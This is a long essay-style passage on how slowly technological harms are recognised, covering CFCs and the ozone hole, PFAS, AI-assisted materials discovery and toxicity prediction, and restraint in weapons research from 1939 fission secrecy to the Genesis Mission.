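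Rowland and Molina had a draft ready by April 1974, within months of starting. They relied largely on reaction rates that other chemists had measured in laboratories. The hazard research was quick once somebody asked the right question, but nobody had asked it for more than forty years.

| Event | Year | Years after first sale |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded production | 1931 | 0 |
| Output reaches about half its 1974 level | 1967 | 36 |
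| Rowland and Molina publish their hypothesis | 1974 | 43 |
| Spring ozone over Halley Bay, Antarctica, starts to fall | Late 1970s | About 47 |
| British scientists report the ozone hole | 1985 | 54 |
| Governments agree the Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 56 |
| Industrial countries end production | 1996 | 65 |

If CFCs are counted as entrenched once output reached half its 1974 level, the build-out took 36 years. The latency was 47 years if it ended when the damage began, or 54 if it ended when scientists reported the damage. If people had learned of the harm only from the ozone hole, the window would therefore have been minus 11 to minus 18 years, meaning that the evidence would have come after CFCs were entrenched. The hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone improved the window to minus seven years.

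### Thirteen years from warning to treaty

The response to CFCs took 13 years from the hypothesis to a binding treaty and about 22 years to the phase-out in industrial countries, both much longer than the six years assumed in the window model. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the European Community adopted a voluntary limit in 1979 and a United Nations working group began drafting a treaty in 1981.

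Growth in other uses offset the reductions from these measures. UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) show that sales for spray cans fell by 48 per cent between 1976 and 1987, while sales for everything else, mainly refrigeration and foam, rose by 83 per cent. By 1987 output was almost back at its 1974 peak. Factories made about 9.0 million tonnes of the two gases in the 13 years between the warning and the treaty, compared with 7.5 million in the previous 44 years.

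The treaty became possible partly because a substitute was within reach. DuPont, the largest producer, identified the refrigerant HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. AFEAS records 189 tonnes of it in 1990 and 132,013 tonnes in 2000.

Governments also agreed to the protocol before evidence linked the ozone hole to CFCs, according to the Open University. They adopted it on 16 September 1987, the same day that a research aircraft over Antarctica found high levels of a chlorine compound where about two thirds of the ozone had already gone. The protocol at first required only a 50 per cent cut by the end of the century. Negotiators raised this to a full phase-out in 1990 and brought the date forward in 1992, after the evidence had become much stronger.

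### What the prediction missed

Rowland and Molina's hypothesis was correct, but it did not predict the ozone hole. They expected chlorine to do the most damage at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. Over Antarctica the loss happened much lower down and within a few weeks each spring, because clouds that form only in extreme cold let chlorine compounds react on their surfaces. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* called the hole "completely unexpected", and *The stratospheric ozone hole* (Crutzen, 1997) called its discovery one of the greatest surprises in atmospheric science. Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel prize with Rowland and Molina, explained in his Nobel lecture that industry could as easily have chosen bromine compounds, which destroy ozone far more efficiently, and that the world might then have had an ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s.

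Better analysis would have found some of the ozone loss sooner. A satellite had measured ozone since the late 1970s, and its lowest October readings over Antarctica fell from 250 units to 175 by 1983, two years before anyone reported the hole. In 1985 statistical studies still found no significant loss over the northern hemisphere. Rowland and Neil Harris then took 56 years of readings from Arosa in Switzerland and analysed each calendar month separately, because ozone varies much more in winter than in summer. They found that winter ozone had fallen since 1970. A later panel found the same at all 18 northern stations with long enough records.

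An AI system that compares such records every day could plausibly have saved a few years, but not the four decades before Rowland's question, because Antarctic ozone had not yet started to fall.

### A build-out three times faster

If CFC production had grown three times as fast, it would have reached its 1974 level in 1945. In reality, ozone over Halley Bay began to fall after factories had made about ten million tonnes of CFCs. If output had stayed at the 1974 level from 1945 on, factories would have passed that total in the mid-1950s. This rough estimate assumes that the same total does the same damage and ignores other chlorine gases.

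Scientists began measuring ozone at Halley Bay in 1956. They expected a spring peak like the one in the Arctic, but readings stayed low and flat until November. They correctly attributed this to the winds that isolate the Antarctic air. With the faster build-out, the ozone would already have been falling when they arrived. Without earlier readings for comparison, they might have mistaken the damage for another natural feature of the Antarctic.

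Lovelock invented his detector in 1957, 26 years after the first sale, and nobody could have found the gas everywhere in the air before then. If build-out had taken 12 years instead of 36, even a warning in 1957 would have come 14 years after build-out ended, a window of minus 14 years. If the warning had still come in 1974, the window would have been minus 31 years. By 1974, factories would have made about 26 million tonnes, more than the 20 million they actually made by 2000.

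### After the phase-out

The harm continued after production ended because the gases stay in the air. The average lifetime is about five years for the solvent methylchloroform, 50 for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12. Ten years after emissions stop, roughly 14 per cent of the methylchloroform remains, compared with 82 per cent of the CFC-11 and 91 per cent of the CFC-12. By 1995 the level of methylchloroform was already falling, CFC-11 had levelled off and CFC-12 was still rising. The WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts the expected recovery of the ozone layer over Antarctica at about 2066, seventy years after industrial countries stopped production.

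That date depends on a forecast that has turned out to be wrong. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators expected only 0.5 per cent to escape and this use to decline. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. At current rates, these emissions would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

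### When producers know first

PFAS chemicals show a different kind of delay. They contain very strong bonds between carbon and fluorine, and they make pans non-stick and fabrics waterproof. The American company 3M began making PFOA, one of the best-known PFAS, in 1947, and DuPont soon used it to produce Teflon.

*The Devil They Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) concluded from the industry's internal documents that companies knew by 1970 that PFAS were highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed, about forty years before public health researchers did. In 1998, 3M told the US Environmental Protection Agency that it had found PFOS, a PFAS compound, in the blood of the general population. In 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the agency's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA. The United States did not set national limits on PFAS in drinking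 water until 2024.

The length of the window therefore depends on whose knowledge is counted. Latency ended around 1970 at the latest for the producers, and roughly thirty years later for everyone else. A toxicity model trained on published studies would have had the same gap, because the key studies were in company files. American law had required companies to report evidence of substantial risk since 1976, so enforcing it could have informed the public years earlier without any new science.

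PFAS also show how restricting one chemical can lead to a similar hazard from its replacement. DuPont replaced PFOA with a related compound, GenX, and the EPA concluded in 2021 that GenX also harms animals at low doses. AI could make such replacements easier to find. A chemist who asks a program for molecules that work like PFOA but fall outside the rules may get thousands of candidates in an afternoon, and those most similar to PFOA may share its dangers.

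### From predicted crystals to products

AI has sped up the first stage of materials research far more than the later ones. In 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that proposes crystals and predicts their energy. The team checked promising candidates with a standard physics calculation and counted a crystal as stable if it would not lower its energy by breaking up into other known materials. They found 2.2 million such crystals, of which 381,000 remained stable after comparison with each other. Before GNoME, researchers knew of about 48,000 stable crystals.

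Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and many contained rare radioactive elements that no manufacturer would use. The energy calculation also assumes absolute zero and does not show how to make the material.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to close that gap. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed powders, heated them and used X-rays to identify the result. In 2023 its team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably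 known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed. The A-Lab team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Self-driving laboratories, in which software uses the result of one experiment to plan the next, have since produced firmer evidence. In 2025 researchers at MIT described a system called CRESt that tried more than 900 compositions and ran 3,500 tests in three months. It found a fuel-cell catalyst that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The same year, a team at North Carolina State University reported that measuring reactions continuously as they ran produced at least ten times as much data as earlier methods.

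| Stage | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 381,000 | Stable crystals proposed by GNoME |
| Synthesised | 736 | GNoME crystals that other laboratories had made independently |
| Synthesised by robots | 41 claimed, none new according to critics | A-Lab compounds |
| Useful in a test | 1 | CRESt's best catalyst, from over 900 compositions |
| Marketed | No reliable count | |

Chemists made 736 of the crystals on GNoME's list, about 0.2 per cent of the total, without its help. These crystals therefore test how well its predictions hold up, but they don't show how many of the others chemists could make.

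The public evidence that AI speeds up materials research comes mostly from laboratories' reports on their own systems. A widely reported 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed more patents with AI, which seemed to show that AI also speeds up the later stages. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

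The hazard from new crystals has so far grown much less than the number of recorded structures. Nobody is exposed to a structure that exists only in a database, and a new material typically takes ten to twenty years to reach the market.

### Predicting toxicity

Toxicity models learn from compounds that laboratories have already tested. They describe each molecule by features such as its size, charge and the groups of atoms it contains, and learn which features are associated with harm. They then predict a new molecule's toxicity largely from its resemblance to the tested ones.

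This works well on familiar compounds. Thomas Luechtefeld, Thomas Hartung and colleagues (2018) tested such a method on nine common safety tests, including those for skin irritation and acute poisoning. It gave the right answer 87 per cent of the time on average, while repeating an animal test reproduced the original result 81 per cent of the time. But most of these tests detect harms that appear within days or weeks, and the data included many compounds similar to those tested.

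Progress since then is harder to see. In 2014 US agencies ran the Tox21 Data Challenge, in which entrants predicted how 647 compounds would behave in tests on cells before seeing the results. Given a random harmful compound and a random harmless one, the winning program would on average rank the harmful one higher about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In 2025 Antonia Ebner and colleagues reran the challenge with newer methods. They found that the 2014 winner was still among the best, and thought it unclear whether the field had made substantial progress in a decade.

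A slow harm is likely to come from a compound unlike those in the data. Researchers can imitate this by leaving a whole chemical family out of the training data and then testing the model on that family. Scores usually drop because the model has not trained on similar compounds. If a developer instead splits the compounds at random, similar ones end up in both the training and test sets, and the score overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar compounds.

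Resemblance can be a badly misleading guide to bioaccumulation, the build-up of a substance in the body. Traditional models predict it from how well a compound dissolves in fat, because pesticides such as DDT build up in fat. PFOA binds to proteins in the blood instead. Under European rules, a substance is bioaccumulative if its concentration in fish is more than 2,000 times that in the water, and PFOA falls far below this. Female rats get rid of half of it within hours, while people take two to four years. A model could have predicted every fish and rat result correctly and still failed to predict that PFOA builds up in people. European regulators classified it as bioaccumulative in 2013, partly because of measurements from exposed people.

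### What regulators accept

Regulators now accept some methods that replace animal tests, mostly for quick and local harms. Under guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, companies can assess whether a substance causes skin allergies by combining laboratory tests with computer predictions. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with antibody drugs, and included AI models of toxicity among the alternatives. In November 2025 the British government said it aimed to end animal tests for skin and eye irritation and skin allergy by the end of 2026.

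Regulators still rely mainly on animal studies to assess cancer, reproductive harm and the effects of long exposure, where they require evidence at all. American law does not generally require a company to test a new industrial chemical before telling the EPA about it, so the agency has long estimated such chemicals' hazards from data on similar compounds. A better model adds information there that nobody would otherwise have. But if a model replaces a two-year animal study, regulators could lose a test that might have caught something new.

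### Harms outside the test

Even a perfect toxicity model would not have flagged CFCs in 1930, because they are safe to breathe at ordinary concentrations. Nobody was looking for damage to ozone, and before Rowland's question a model would have had no examples of it to learn from. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what might go wrong but not how likely it is, from ignorance, where they do not know what to ask. It gives ozone holes as an example of the surprises that come from ignorance. AI reduces uncertainty when it estimates a known kind of harm more accurately. To reduce ignorance, it would have to connect facts from separate fields, as Rowland and Molina did.

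A simpler safeguard is to ask how long a substance lasts. Ian Cousins and colleagues (2019) argued that high persistence alone is a reason for concern, because a persistent pollutant keeps accumulating as long as people release it. If a factory releases 1,000 tonnes a year of a gas that lasts five years, the amount in the air levels off at 5,000 tonnes, but if the gas lasts 100 years, the amount eventually reaches 100,000 tonnes. If the longer-lived gas then proves harmful, there is twenty times as much of it in the air, and it remains long after a ban.

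Persistence is also easier to predict than harm. Rowland and Molina calculated in the mid-1970s that CFC-11 would last 40 to 55 years and that CFC-12 would last 75 to 150. Measurements twenty years later gave lifetimes of 50 and 102 years. Chemists could have suspected that CFCs and PFAS would last, since manufacturers sold both for their resistance to heat and chemical attack.

A workable rule would apply only to persistent substances that also escape into air, water or living things in large amounts, because sand and glass are persistent too, and materials are often useful because they last. Such a rule would have covered CFCs in spray cans decades before anyone knew that they damaged the ozone layer, but not CFCs in a sealed refrigerator that its owner returned for recycling. It would also delay some harmless products, and governments would have to decide which uses justify an exception.

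### Testing the predictions in advance

The best way to find out whether prediction can replace waiting is to collect predictions before the results exist. The US National Toxicology Program tried this around 1990, when it published a list of 44 chemicals whose rodent cancer studies were still under way and invited predictions. Experts who combined chemical structure with short laboratory tests were right about three quarters of the time. The purely computational methods of the day did worse, and some were close to chance.

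A modern version could have each model rank new substances by expected harm as companies register them. An independent body would keep the rankings sealed while laboratories tested some substances from the top of the list, some from the bottom and some at random. The last two groups would be needed to find harms the models had missed. The list would need enough compounds from unfamiliar families, and the models would have to beat a simple rule, such as flagging anything persistent or closely related to a known poison.

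Twenty harmful compounds from unfamiliar families could be enough for the test. If a model caught 16 of them, it would have done something a coin flip would do less than one time in a hundred. But if one new compound in twenty is harmful, laboratories would have to test about 400 to find those 20. That is practical for cell tests and for measuring how long a compound stays in blood. Full cancer studies on 400 compounds would cost far more, and no study of a few years can reproduce thirty years of human exposure.

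Companies could supply part of the answer much sooner. Their archives contain unpublished results, some decades old, on compounds that no public model was trained on. If regulators required firms to give these results to an independent body, it could test today's models against them within months.

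## Can a known danger be held back under rivalry? The test in weapons research

CFCs and PFAS did harm that nobody intended, and people took decades to notice it. The information problem is small for weapons, because their makers intend the harm and know what it will be. The power problem starts early, because a state that fears a rival wants the weapon before anyone has built it, and secrecy hides the work from people who might object. If states cannot restrain a technology whose danger they understand, better forecasts of harm will achieve little in this field.

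Researchers are uncertain only whether a new weapon will work, and they usually find out by doing the first part of the development work. In the window model, hazard research then takes as long as development. Since the hazard lies in the design, the window is zero. Physicists were in nearly this position with uranium in 1939.

### Fission in the spring of 1939

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei, and the reaction can grow into an explosion. Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that acting would seem premature to many people until it was too late.

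The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews. News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, a refugee without a job or home, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

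Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was the only other one running the same kind of experiment. He warned of bombs and said physicists might have to stop publishing, but he made no definite request. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy.

| Date | Event | Days since Szilard's letter |
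|---|---|---|
| 2 February 1939 | Szilard writes to Joliot | 0 |
| 3 March | Szilard and Walter Zinn detect neutrons from fission | 29 |
| 16 March | The Columbia groups send their papers to *Physical Review* | 42 |
| 31 March | Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cables Paris with a plan | 57 |
| 7 April | Joliot refuses | 64 |
| 22 April | *Nature* prints the French estimate of neutrons per fission | 79 |
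| 27 April 1940 | A US government committee leaves censorship to the physicists | 450 |
| 15 June 1940 | *Physical Review* prints a revealing letter from Berkeley | 499 |

The French heard nothing more for eight weeks and assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported that fission does release neutrons. Fermi thought this left no secret to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons released per fission was still worth hiding, because it determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Fermi reluctantly agreed to let a senior colleague, George Pegram, decide.

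Weisskopf's cable of 31 March set out a workable scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promptly promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back future results. The editor of *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, also agreed to take part. So did Niels Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep the secret from military experts.

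Joliot's refusal ended the plan. The French paper of 22 April convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, although its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission was higher than the true figure of about 2.5. In Germany, three scientists wrote to the government about uranium. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government.

Henry Smyth's official American account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes Joliot's refusal to delay publication to the appearance of a single letter. Weart finds several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team expected somebody else to publish if they waited, and they needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They had heard of the scheme only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They had probably also read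 an American press release that wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with announcing their discovery first.

Szilard had 79 days between his letter and the publication that mattered, and 57 of them passed before he made a definite request. Once he made it, most people answered within about a week. The plan failed mainly because it needed everyone's agreement, so a single laboratory could end it. Faster research would still have made things worse. At ten times the speed, as in the compressed century that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, the 79 days would have been about eight, and Joliot's team took a week just to discuss one telegram.

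### The censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, publication continued almost as before. In February 1940 Szilard asked *Physical Review* to hold back his paper on how to build a reactor. He also suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publishing, since they had not yet established their reputations. The government committee on uranium did nothing about secrecy beyond passing on an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

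That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which determines whether a reactor can use carbon to slow them down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but Pegram eventually persuaded him to withhold the result. German scientists later measured the same quantity wrongly, gave up on carbon, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's value could conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is hard to know, because the German army also decided in 1942 not to fund an industrial-scale project.

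Hazard research is awkward here because the measurement physicists needed to learn whether the danger was real also provided much of the knowledge needed to build a reactor.

The letter of 15 June described one step towards making plutonium, which was used in one of the two bombs dropped on Japan, and physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better way to stop such papers. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and become chairman of its small committee on uranium publications, and he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission. The committee would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest among a few researchers, and he expected those to be published later with their original dates. Within weeks the censorship was complete, about 18 months before the United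 States entered the war.

Fear had grown since 1939. As German troops overran France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Breit wrote to editors from an official position, which Szilard had never had. The scheme protected credit for discoveries and required no agreement from anyone in Paris. Physicists could control publication because nearly all their papers passed through a few journals.

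According to the physicist Herbert York, the lack of any American reaction to a Soviet discovery also helped convince Soviet scientists that the United States had a large secret project. The physicists were holding back news of a weapon, while their own side went on to build it and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Hiding results from an enemy to finish first is much easier than giving up a weapon the enemy may build.

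### What competition does to criticism

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that competition keeps rivals on the same design and also dulls the judgement of the people in charge. In weapons research, secrecy dulls their judgement further.

Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, illustrate his point. *The Origin of MIRV* traces the American idea to the early 1960s. The United States put such missiles in silos in 1970 and held its lead for five years, until the Soviet Union did the same. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use up all 100 missiles to destroy 50. With ten warheads per missile, 20 missiles could destroy all 100. Striking first then looks attractive to both sides, so both are less safe than before.

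Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser when the missiles went into service, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. The United States and Russia agreed in 1993 to remove multiple warheads from their land-based missiles, but the treaty never took effect.

### Faster design and faster fielding

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, links the supercomputers of the US national laboratories with AI models to speed up research. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that rivalry, particularly with China, sets the programme's priorities and time horizons. Seven of its 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One is to tighten the handoff between warhead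 designers and producers. An official request for ideas from industry lists faster nuclear weapons development as a goal.

The best-documented result so far is a test vehicle called Aires Tide, which measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight and carries no warhead. An AI model generated thousands of designs, engineers chose one, and a large metal printer built it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, dropped it twice from 32,000 feet in May 2026. NNSA (2026) reports that the work was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing, but nobody outside the agency has checked these figures.

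Brandon Williams, who runs the agency, is more cautious about warheads, writing in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, an article for War on the Rocks, that they still take years to develop. Just loading the commercial AI model onto a secure computer at Los Alamos took an industry team most of a year. Suppose a new warhead takes 12 years, two of them for design. If AI made design seven times faster, the warhead would still take more than ten years, because the other ten go to testing, certification and factories. The United States has struggled for years to make enough plutonium cores.

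Reusing existing parts has shortened that process more clearly than AI has. The agency finished the first B61-13 bomb in May 2025, less than two years after the government announced it, because the design closely followed a bomb already in production.

In July 2026 NNSA unveiled plans for supercomputers whose processors could cut discovery time "from months to minutes", but this refers to faster calculation, not faster fielding. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Scientific American that AI is "just another way of doing computers", which weapons laboratories have used since the 1940s. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that federal agencies have committed more than five billion dollars, but the programme's director says funding still limits it.

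Explosives and propellants, which researchers call energetic materials, show a similar gap. In 2018 Daniel Elton and colleagues found that machine-learning models could usefully predict some properties of these compounds after training on only about a hundred of them. Such predictions help chemists choose what to study, but a weapon also needs a material that is safe to handle, stable for decades and affordable. American chemists first made the powerful explosive CL-20 in the 1980s, but its cost and sensitivity have kept it out of most weapons. No public evidence shows that AI has shortened the work of turning a promising compound into a usable weapon material. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons work, reports in *Project Genesis at LLNL* that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory develops new explosives and has a large role in Genesis.

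Small drones, by contrast, change quickly. Soldiers and analysts of the war in Ukraine usually estimate that each side takes a few weeks to a few months to respond to the other's changes. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, and Ukrainian units were using their own within about a year. Drones change this fast mostly because they use cheap commercial parts and pilots tell the makers within days what failed. AI has helped some drones keep tracking a target after losing their radio link, but there is little public evidence that it has shortened the design cycle.

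AI can be applied to production separately from design. The US standards agency NIST has started a project that aims to raise drone production capability tenfold in two years. If it succeeds, it will speed up the stages after design, which are the slowest in nuclear weapons programmes.

A state that gives up a kind of drone may be at a military disadvantage within months, while a state that delays a warhead has years to reverse the decision. Restraint therefore looks more feasible for warheads, provided each side can see what the other is doing.

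### Toxic compounds

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery model could be used to generate highly toxic compounds, including known chemical weapons. They synthesised none of the compounds and published the result as a warning.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, held a conference on AI in Morocco in 2024. Its scientific advisers set up a temporary working group on AI the following year. The ban already covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a list, so governments did not have to predict what chemists or software would invent.

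Enforcing the ban on chemical weapons is harder than defining what it covers. OPCW inspectors visit declared plants and can analyse samples, but they have no routine way to see what a chemist designs on a computer. A country's declaration of its stocks can also mislead them. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up the chemical weapons it declared, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

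### Whether rivals can hold back

Supporters of restraint can point out that few states can build the most destructive weapons. Nuclear programmes also need large plants that satellites can see, and each side has reason to fear what the other would do with a new weapon. States have acted on that fear. Only North Korea has carried out a known nuclear test explosion since 1998, although the treaty banning such tests has never come into force.

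Opponents reply that design work is nearly invisible and that no state can check a rival's progress. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The new tools are also built to hide design work from rivals. The model behind Aires Tide, for example, runs on classified computers with no connection to outside networks.

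*Arms Control and Arms Race* explains that a state's willingness to comply with an agreement depends on whether it believes the other side will comply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state loses 20 by racing, whatever its rival does. If it holds back, it loses nothing when the rival also holds back, and 100 when the rival secretly builds the weapon. Without monitoring, the state should hold back only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below 20 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 40 per cent, it should hold back only if monitoring would catch a cheat at least 63 per cent of the time, early enough to limit the loss to 20.

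AI could let more states, and perhaps smaller groups, do design work that once needed rare experts, although it does not supply plutonium or enriched uranium. Metal printers could make production harder to detect. The machine that built Aires Tide is the same model that SpaceX uses for rocket engines, so finding one in a factory would not prove that the factory makes weapons. Faster production would also leave less time between the first sign of cheating and a finished weapon, so monitoring that was once quick enough might detect cheating too late.

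But AI can also improve monitoring. One of the Genesis challenges is to search satellite images, sensor readings and public records for signs of hidden nuclear material, and another is to trace such material to its source. These tools work best on things that leave physical traces, so they would do little to reveal a new warhead design stored on a classified computer.

Williams also argues that the ability to field new weapons quickly discourages rivals from trying to gain an advantage. In the example, if a state could catch up fast enough to cut its loss from 100 to 40, it would do better to hold back even without monitoring, given the same 40 per cent chance of cheating. Speed can therefore make restraint easier to reverse, as Collingridge would have wanted. But Williams wants to use this speed to develop weapons beyond the current programme, and a rival that sees this has reason to do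 the same. He rejects the term "arms race" and calls the contest a "capabilities race", but the new name may not reassure China or Russia.

### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence of restraint under rivalry would be a state limiting a weapon that its laboratories are developing with AI, before any rival has fielded it but when one clearly could. Stopping work that had already failed would not count, nor would the secrecy of 1940, because it left the American programme running. No state is publicly known to have limited an AI-assisted weapon in this way.

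In a similar case that did not involve AI, governments agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban was easy to accept because armies had other ways to win battles and the injury disgusted the public. A limit on a weapon that generals badly want would be much stronger evidence that rivals can hold back a known danger.

The limit would also have to apply to something a rival can see. Satellites can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Each side could track the other's missile tests, so the best time to stop multiple warheads was before the first American flight tests in 1968. Under a later treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory from 1988, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They checked what left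 each plant without needing to see any designs.

A similar agreement today could ban flight tests of a particular kind of new warhead and put inspectors at the few sites able to make its plutonium parts. It could leave AI design work unrestricted, since neither side could check it. If the agreement lasted several years while both sides' laboratories kept getting faster, it would show that states can still control a weapon when they can no longer monitor its design. If one side tested the warhead within months of signing, it would suggest that fast design had already made such agreements ineffective.
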